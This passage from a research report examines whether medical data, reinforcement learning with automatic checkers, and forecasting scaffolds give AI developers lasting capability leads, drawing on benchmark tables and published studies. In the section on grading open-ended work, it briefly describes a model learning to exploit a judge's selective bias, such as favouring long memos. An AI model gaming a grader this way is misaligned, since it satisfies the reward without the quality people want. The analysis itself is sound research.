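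| Medical knowledge | after fine-tuning | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | no examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | after fine-tuning | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
| Medical images | no examples | 16 | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Medical images | three examples | 16 | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |
| Medical images | after fine-tuning | 6 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

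Before fine-tuning, the medical models lost more often than they won on every kind of question. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost on medical knowledge both with and without examples, but its absolute scores were low.

The losses probably overstate the harm of medical training, because many were failures to answer in the expected form rather than gaps in medical knowledge. The models could write any text as an answer, and some medical models wrote irrelevant text or refused to answer. When the researchers restricted every model to the letters of the answer options, the share of losses on medical knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and the share of wins rose to 16.9%.

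Two medical models, Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B, did far better than their base model on clinical notes when the prompt contained no examples, with gains of around 20 points or more on some tests. But the base model had never learned to follow instructions, while the medical models' training data included conversations. They may have gained mostly from learning to respond to a request, which requires no medical text. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel's advantage disappeared, although Med42-v1 kept most of its advantage.

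The medical models showed the clearest benefit when the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's training questions. On medical knowledge, the medical models then won more than half of the comparisons and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. The best general models in the MedQA table improved by about 1.4 points a month between December 2022 and September 2024, so that gain would be a lead of a little over a month. This conversion is rough because it applies the progress of the largest models on one exam to smaller models on several.

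Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models had already learned most of what the extra training could teach. Nearly all the medical models whose developers disclosed their data had trained on papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and common pre-training collections often include the same papers. After fine-tuning, medical models built on the newer Llama 3 also tended to beat their base models less often than those built on Llama 2, as expected if each generation of general models learns more medicine. This comparison is only a hint, because each model took at most four tests of medical knowledge after fine-tuning.

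The general models in these pairs all date from 2024 or earlier. The pattern suggests that public medical text would add little to the general models of 2026, but only new paired tests could confirm this.

### How earlier comparisons overstated the gain

Developers of medical models had often reported much larger benefits. Jeong and colleagues checked the publications behind the nine model families they tested. Three of them did not compare the medical model with its own base model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant. A medical model built on a recent general model can easily beat an older medical model even if its medical training added nothing. In some comparisons, the models were also prepared differently. Meditron, for example, was fine-tuned on a set of exam questions and compared with Clinical-Camel, which was only prompted.

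Using the same prompt for both models favours whichever model the prompt suits. To measure this effect, the researchers chose prompts for the medical models alone and gave the same prompts to the base models. With three examples, Clinical-Camel went from winning none of its medical-knowledge comparisons and losing 36.4% to winning 54.5% and losing none, although neither model had changed.

Ignoring statistical uncertainty adds to the error, because every tiny difference counts as a win or a loss. When the researchers ignored it and also chose prompts only for the medical models, those models' share of wins on medical knowledge without examples in the prompt rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. On images it rose from 6.3% to 62.5%. Someone using the looser method would have concluded that adding medical data was a powerful lever.

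### Clinical work and data that general models have not seen

An exam score is a poor guide to how useful a model would be in a hospital. Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 two sets of official practice questions, some of which referred to a photograph, graph or chart. The version they tested could not see images, yet with five examples in the prompt it answered 70% of these image questions correctly in one set and 80% in the other. It could often work out the answer from the description of the patient and the answer options, which a radiologist who has only the scan would not have.

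Writing longer answers is closer to some real uses than answering exam questions. Singhal and colleagues asked doctors to compare Med-PaLM 2's answers to 1,066 questions from the public with answers written by other doctors. They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers on eight of nine criteria, including agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm. Its answers were also longer, which may have helped. This comparison provides little evidence about the value of medical data, because it did not include a general model. The earlier comparison of Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM is more informative. A small amount of material from clinicians improved the longer answers but not the exam score, so domain data can have benefits that an exam does not measure.

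Clinical notes provide the best evidence on which data helps. Unlike published papers, they are full of abbreviations, unfinished sentences and mistakes. Before fine-tuning, neither the medical nor the general models did consistently well on them. After Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task, all of them did well, and nine out of ten comparisons between medical and general models were ties. Four of the training sets, for detecting asthma, diabetes, obesity and heart disease, had only 441 to 457 notes each. A few hundred labelled examples of the right kind helped more than a large collection of medical papers, and they helped a general model about as much as a medical one.

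A lead from domain data may therefore last longest where the data are private. Anyone can download published papers, but patient records are confidential, and researchers usually need permission to use even anonymised ones. A hospital could fine-tune each new general model on its own labelled records and stay ahead of the unmodified version, though none of these studies measured how long that lead would last. The lead would belong to whoever controls the records, so a protective project would need access to them as well as to a good model.

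The image results are weaker evidence against a lasting lead than they seem. Both medical image models had learned mainly from figures in published papers, which are fewer and more carefully chosen than the scans in a hospital's archive. Five of the eight image tests also had only 25 questions each, too few to detect a modest improvement. Biological sequences differ from ordinary text even more than scans do, and the protein language models behind ESMFold and SimpleFold show how much a model can learn from them. For scans and sequences, the fair test would again compare the same general model before and after training on data that its developers did not have.

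## Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically

Reinforcement learning requires only questions and a way to score the model's answers, whereas fine-tuning a model on medical questions, for example, requires good answers for it to imitate. When a program does the scoring, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or by running the model's code, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming contests, and developers can use it to train any skill for which they have such a program.

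### How one group of answers changes the model

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, as the K2 Team's algorithm did. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, give the formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the algorithm makes that answer more or less likely:

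advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantage is 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 for each right answer and −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong answer. The table shows how these numbers change as the model improves.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
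|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model. The algorithm applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, including any clumsy steps in a correct solution. It also limits how far one batch can move the model. With the common limit of 20%, the algorithm stops using the batch to push up a token's probability once it has risen from 10% to 12%.

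If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 questions in six subjects. They started with about 685,000 questions and discarded, among others, those that a weak model solved at least 15 times out of 16 and those that a strong model never solved. They kept only 3,600 of the 232,000 science questions, partly because they filtered science more strictly to compensate for noisier data and a less reliable checker.

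### Why some skills improve first

As with AlphaZero's three board games, the algorithm is general, and developers select which capabilities to improve by choosing the training tasks. But an automatic checker is much easier to build for some tasks than for others. A team can write one for algebra in an afternoon but may struggle to build one for tax law at all.

Guru uses three kinds of checker. In mathematics, logic, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it), software extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. In programming, it runs the model's code and gives a reward only if it passes every test. In science, because correct answers can be worded differently, a small language model checks whether the answer matches the reference.

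AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to check. The table applies them to a contest problem with a numerical answer and to a memo advising a government on whether to license AI developers.

| Wei's condition | Contest problem | Policy memo |
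|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | yes | no |
| Checking takes seconds | yes | no, reading takes an hour and results take years |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | yes | only with many expert readers |
| The check closely tracks quality | mostly | no, readers' politics and taste affect it |
| Solutions can be ranked by degree | no, only right or wrong | yes, roughly |

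The contest problem fails the last condition, that answers can be scored by degree, and the memo roughly meets it, yet reinforcement learning has improved models far more at contest mathematics. That condition seems to matter least for an algorithm like GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem. Each answer is either right or wrong, but the share that are right gives a graded score. A model that solved a problem in two of eight attempts last week and five of eight this week is improving.

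Programming meets most of the conditions but has a noisier check. According to *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, and a sound one can fail because of a formatting problem. In that study, models trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions showed consistently larger gains for mathematics than for code, which the paper attributes partly to this noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones as separate error rates, since a checker can make one error often and the other rarely.

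Willison (2025) quotes a similar list from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that a model must be able to start a task again, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward. The first requirement adds to Wei's list. A model can attempt an algebra problem a thousand times, but a government can't adopt that many versions of a licensing law to see which works best.

The early reasoning models fit the pattern. *o1 a technical primer* notes that OpenAI's o1 improved greatly on mathematics, code and other tasks with something close to a correct answer, while its creative writing stagnated. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because OpenAI presumably also chose to train on subjects where it could check answers automatically. Even a skill that is easy to check will improve late if nobody builds a training set for it.

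### Which skills improve together

Training a model on one subject may also improve it on others, which would make the choice of tasks less selective. To measure this, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same base model on 3,000 questions from each of Guru's six subjects. They used base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested every copy on 13 tasks.

Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on other subjects, but improved at logic, simulation and table tasks mainly when trained on them directly. The researchers think the base models had already seen so much mathematics, code and science in pre-training that almost any training in reasoning could bring out what they had learned. Training on other subjects raised scores more on easy mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones.

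Such training can improve some skills much more than others, as a comparison with an outside model shows. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, while the model trained on all of Guru scored 34.9%. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the Guru model 45.2%. The two models were trained on different amounts of data, but that hardly explains why each did better on a different test.

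Developers can also make training more selective by choosing harder questions within a subject. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the smaller model on difficult mathematics problems instead of problems of all difficulties, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *When Domains Interact*) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 5,000 questions from one subject at a time. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

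| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on mathematics added 25.7 points to the mathematics score, but training on the other three subjects added an average of 21.1, so only 4.6 points depended on choosing mathematics. The same calculation for logic gives 68.1 points. A developer could therefore have kept a model weak at logic by leaving logic out of training, but doing the same with mathematics would hardly have limited its mathematical ability.

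Some of the spillover in this table may have little to do with reasoning. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the model scored only around 10% before training. It probably gave many answers in a form the checker could not read. It also started at about 40% on the mathematics test, MATH500, where another team measured 71.6% for the same base model. Any training that teaches a model to finish its answer and put it in the right place will look like transfer between subjects.

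Later training can also undo a selective gain. In the same study, a model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one trained on science alone. A model trained in the opposite order scored 2.5 points higher.

### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most models that had become good at mathematics had not improved as much in other subjects. Gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models fine-tuned on worked solutions.

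To check whether the training method was the cause, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and another was trained by reinforcement learning using only the final answers. Each column of the table shows the average score on four tests. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical exam questions, while "other tasks" includes following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

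| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The study prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Fine-tuning more than halved the score on other tasks, while reinforcement learning raised it. This is probably because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model wrote itself, whereas fine-tuning trains it to copy another model's writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than fine-tuning did.

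The gain in other reasoning is less impressive than it looks. Most of it comes from the planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on mathematics questions from the same source, and their ACPBench score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%. The two teams' scores after training are close, so they probably differed in how they prompted or marked the base model.

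Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average proportional gain on other tests by the average proportional gain in mathematics. When a starting score is very low, even a small improvement is a large proportional gain. By our calculation, leaving out ACPBench reduces the measure for other reasoning from about 80% to about 15%. Mathematics practice did help elsewhere, but by much less than the published figure suggests.

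Cheng, Huang and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, and many of the side effects reversed.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
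| Refusals (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Gemma's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, and it gained little in mathematics, so it had less to transfer to other tasks. That would explain its smaller side effects, but not why tool use rose in one model and fell in the other. The refusal scores also matter to anyone planning a protective application, because Qwen did worse on a safety test after training only on mathematics.

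The contrast between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning has not held up well either. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that earlier comparisons gave the two methods unequal amounts of data. In their own setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics question, while fine-tuning used one correct solution. Fine-tuning did almost as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning when it was given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found (about 39,000), and about as well when it was also given the failed attempts (about 138,000 attempts in all).

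Their best fine-tuned model did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its training examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result still suggests that a rival can copy the benefits of reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on a trained model's answers, which would shorten any lead. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that fine-tuned models often get worse at other subjects before they get better, so a short experiment can miss the improvement. They too found that reasoning improved while safety deteriorated.

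Studies disagree on how well training on mathematics transfers to other subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that it helped every other subject tested and was the strongest source of transfer, while training on SQL, a database language, stayed the most isolated. Yang, Liu and colleagues rank mathematics among the least transferable of their six subjects. With the same amount of training, practice on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while practice on mathematics raised them by 5.0. The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, and their disagreement is unsurprising given the results for Qwen and Gemma.

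Transfer between similar tasks is easier to find. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a large model, with reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside programming tests, including tests that used unfamiliar scaffolding. In the examples the researchers read, the trained model had become more careful about implementing the whole specification and testing its own work, habits that would be equally useful for building cyberweapons and the tools to defend against them.

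None of these experiments measured a lead in months, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a clue to how hard such gains are to match, because they tested the models with many attempts per problem. Training on mathematics raised Qwen's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 25. A rival with spare compute and a way to check answers could therefore get many of the same answers without the training. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so a lead in a skill like that should be harder to match by repeated sampling.

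### Work without an answer key

GRPO usually relies on automatic checkers, which philosophy, policy advice and much of safety research lack. Training a model on checkable subjects could also improve its work in these fields, but the experiments above give little reason to expect that. The alternative is to train a model to grade answers.

The oldest such grader is a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Where and What to Reward?*) compared one with an ordinary answer checker by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions or chat requests at a time, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, here another language model, prefers the model's reply to a reference reply.

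| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics with reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat with reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat without an answer key produced nearly the same gains in mathematics and code as training on mathematics. This fits poorly with a simple version of Wei's law, although the answer checker still helped a little on the hardest contest problems. Models trained with the answer checker lagged far behind in conversation. General-Reasoner, which had practised on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Even a great deal more practice on checkable questions was therefore a poor substitute for grading open-ended work directly.

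The main weakness of this result is that one model gave the rewards and another judged the outcome, so both may favor the same qualities in a reply. The advantage persisted on a second test after Yin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting. Still, the result may not extend to arguments in ethics, because a sound argument is very different from a pleasant reply to an everyday request.

A rubric tries to make the grader more exact by splitting quality into separate criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an ordinary answer check as a rubric with a single criterion. With more criteria, a simple version of the reward is a weighted average:

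reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for the licensing memo might give 3 points for describing current law correctly, 2 for estimating costs and 5 for answering the best objection. A memo that did only the first and last would receive 8/10 = 0.8. But somebody still has to decide whether the memo has answered the objection.

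The best evidence that rubrics work comes from medicine. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) used HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians, but had the models write their own rubrics. In all three models tested, these rubrics led to better results than asking a model for one overall judgement, and in two of the three, the results were similar to those from the physicians' rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with ordinary checkers for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

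Model judges have also done well at choosing between finished attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports 78.2% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 73.3% on a medical benchmark. But in both subjects, people can check whether the judge was right. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics could draw on established medicine, and programmers can run a software fix against its tests. Philosophers have no comparable way to check whether a judge has been rewarding good philosophy.

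If a judge gives every memo in a group one point too many, the error does no harm, because the group average rises by the same amount and the advantages stay the same. An error that favours some memos over others changes the advantages. If the judge slightly overrates long memos, each round of training makes long memos more likely, and the model can end up writing them habitually. The blind spot that NVIDIA's judges shared at the mathematics Olympiad was a selective error of this kind.

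*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that people constantly overlook such flaws. It claims that thoroughly researching any object in one's house will usually reveal defects that the buyer never noticed and the maker therefore had no incentive to fix. The essay is a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who is more optimistic that people can recognise good work they could not have produced. If the essay is right, a model trained to satisfy a grader will improve in the ways the grader notices and stay bad in the others. The household example is an intuition rather than a measurement, and markets do correct some defects when reviewers take products apart. But a safety researcher reading a long argument that a system is harmless can miss flaws in much the same way as the buyer.

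Some parts of hard-to-check work can be separated out and checked. Lean can confirm that a formalised philosophical argument is valid, though not that its premises are true. Forecasts, which many policy memos depend on, can be scored once the events have happened. In safety research, a team can hide a fault in a program or a model and reward an AI system for finding it. That would probably speed up progress at finding planted faults, but it is hard to check whether real faults are similar enough for the skill to carry over.

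## Forecasting: tests and training data for a capability thought to be protective

Forecasting is one of the few open-ended tasks whose answers can eventually be checked against events. People who want protective applications early often make it a high priority, because a good forecast could warn of a danger in time to act. Many of them have tried to speed up progress in AI forecasting by running tournaments, training models on old questions and building software around existing models. General models were improving at forecasting at the same time, so we have to separate that improvement from what these efforts added.

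### Scoring a probability

Most of this work concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March. The forecaster gives a probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the Brier score as the most common measure of accuracy:

Brier score = average of (outcome − probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first one happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.163. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

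The score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 90% instead gives 0.25, the same as saying 50%, and saying 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Brier scores from different studies are hard to compare because some question sets are easier than others and the formula varies. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of past events for testing and training forecasters, uses a version in which an uninformed guess between two options scores 0.5.

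Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the first problem by comparing forecasters on the same questions. For two forecasters A and B, its head-to-head score is:

score of A against B = 100 × ln(A's probability / B's probability)

Both probabilities are the ones they gave to whatever actually happened. If A gave it 60% and B gave it 70%, A scores −15.4.

### A reward and a target

A benchmark can speed up progress in forecasting in two ways. The more direct is to use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. *FutureWorld* (2026) does this with GRPO, the algorithm described in the previous section. The reward is the negative Brier score, and an answer without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.

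Forecasts are scored against actual outcomes, so the reward doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But it comes late, because a question about next June can't be scored until then. The reward is also noisy. Events that a model correctly gives a 70% chance still fail to happen 30% of the time, so developers need thousands of questions. Many developers avoid the wait by training on questions that have already resolved and giving the model only documents from before the answer was known.

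A benchmark also gives developers something to compete for. Metaculus (2026) offers $175,000 a year in prizes for forecasting bots, and a high place in a public ranking helps a startup find customers. Developers also train on Metaculus's old questions. Metaculus says that nobody can train on its benchmark directly, because the answers don't exist yet, but that is true only of the live questions.

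### Retrieval, ForecastBench and the bot tournaments

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and colleagues at Berkeley, was an early attempt to match a human crowd. Their system searched for news articles, summarised the relevant ones and combined several forecasts from GPT-4. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4 on explanations it had written that led to better forecasts than the crowd's. Without search or fine-tuning, the Brier score was about 0.206. Search lowered it to 0.186, and adding fine-tuning lowered it to 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. This targeted work closed almost half of the gap, mostly by giving the model news articles.

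ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's "market" questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, while its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics. All are unresolved when the systems answer. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus' synthesis of 11 of its own analyses.

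Metaculus began its bot tournaments in 2024. In most seasons, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") also answer some of the questions, and Metaculus compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which search the news, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. The prompt has barely changed since 2024, so their scores indicate how well general models forecast with little help. The table uses figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and, for the last row, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

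| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval | Best plain bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 4th |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 6th |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 1st |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 2nd |
| Fall 2025 | – | – | 14th |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 18th |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | – | – |

A score of −20 means that, on average, the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 82% as much probability as the Pros did. At −1.3, the figure is about 99%. The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for the first four seasons and then nearly caught up within a year.

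### Training on resolved questions

Several teams have trained models on the outcomes of past events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early experiments by Turtel and colleagues improved Brier scores by 5–10%. It also warns that after enough training a model may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, which probably means it has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

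*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 50,000 questions made from news articles, plus 2,000 old Metaculus questions. Each news question required a name or other short answer and a probability. With the Brier score as the only reward, the model learned less than it could have on hard questions, because a low-confidence answer earns nearly the same reward whether it is right or wrong. Adding a bonus for correct answers raised accuracy further without worsening the Brier score, and the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

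In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model trained with a similar method beat both its untrained base model and much larger models on 293 Metaculus questions. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.179 for the trained model and 0.211 for the untrained Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters. The British startup Mantic used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and raised its score on old Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means an uninformed guess and 100 means certainty in the right answer.

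The trained models clearly improved on their starting models but didn't beat the best general ones. Metaculus found that Mantic's model matched Gemini 3 Pro and that the others fell short of the frontier models of their time. In May 2026 the best plain frontier model scored about 16 points per question below the Pros, so the trained models were presumably at least as far behind. Only the large companies can freely train their closed models, and Metaculus lists the effect of doing so as an open question.

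*AlphaBet* (2026) helps to explain what such training can improve. It proves that a forecaster's shortfall from the best possible score is the sum of two parts:

shortfall = information gap + reporting gap

Suppose a news report reveals whether an event's chance is 90% or 10%, and both are equally likely beforehand. A model that finds the report and forecasts the right probability has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A model that misses the report can do no better than forecast 50%, which scores 0.25, so its information gap is 0.16. A model that finds the report but forecasts 70% instead of 90%, or 30% instead of 10%, scores 0.13, so its reporting gap is 0.04.

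Developers can reduce the reporting gap without training the model. In Platt scaling, they fit a simple curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, then use it to adjust new forecasts, for example by pulling overconfident ones towards 50%. Metaculus found that this improved its bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A 10% improvement on a score of 0.18 is 0.018, so Platt scaling might have achieved part of reinforcement learning's gain with much less compute. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for tests that compare the two methods with the same model, data and compute.

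A trained forecaster's lead can also shrink because its knowledge becomes outdated. Metaculus cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Access to current news reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

### Where the bots stand

An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

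Anyone can enter the cup, so its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Its questions also resolve within four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a writer who works with Preseen, one of the startups, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

The comparison with Metaculus' Pros is stricter, and by the summer of 2026 the bots had almost drawn level with them. Wilson puts the Pros' lead at 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

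In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters on that benchmark. The best was from the startup Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. A straight-line projection from October 2025 had put parity in November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

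However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute compares them with new systems on new questions by statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

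### Better models or better scaffolding?

Scaffolding for forecasting guides a model through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial of a system by the startup FutureSearch. The system started three subagents and read 16 websites in the first two minutes. It took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040.

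In Metaculus's Fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding beat a plain bot that used the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points a question. The best general models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the bots' margin by that monthly gain, as in this report's formula for lead time, gives a lead of 6 to 12 months. Metaculus estimates about nine.

Better models contributed more overall than targeted work did. By Metaculus' figures, plain bots gained roughly 16 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released about 18 months apart. If scaffolding adds another 8 points, about two-thirds of the total improvement came from better models and one-third from targeted work. Until the middle of 2025, nearly all of the improvement came from better models, since a plain bot finished first in one season and second in the next.

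The estimate of a third for scaffolding could be too high. The five best of 134 bots will usually include some lucky ones, and in the spring of 2026 the margins of error for the top ten were about as large as the supposed benefit of scaffolding. The plain bots may also have fallen from 2nd to 18th place because other developers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus did not change its own bots. Nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered its spring survey had used GPT-5.4, but the best plain bot used GPT-5.1.

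Some of the benefit may come from extra compute. Prize winners in the Fall 2025 survey made about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for the others. Metaculus also ran eight models with both normal and high reasoning effort, and all eight scored better with high effort. Raising the effort, which requires no knowledge of forecasting, increased GPT-5.1's average score from 4.6 to 11.3, a gain equal to more than seven months of general progress.

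It is also unclear whether better models make scaffolding more or less useful. Metaculus thinks models have become much better at using it since Fall 2025. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, a bot maker's blog post, argues that improvements from outside the model get harder to find as models improve. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* informally estimated that general models were about six months behind the specialised forecasters, which is close to Metaculus' estimate.

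A lead of six to nine months is similar to the leads in mathematics and programming contests, and Liang's bot shows that it can be very cheap to get. Putting more into a bot doesn't reliably lengthen the lead. Among the bot makers Metaculus surveyed, hours of work were almost unrelated to score.

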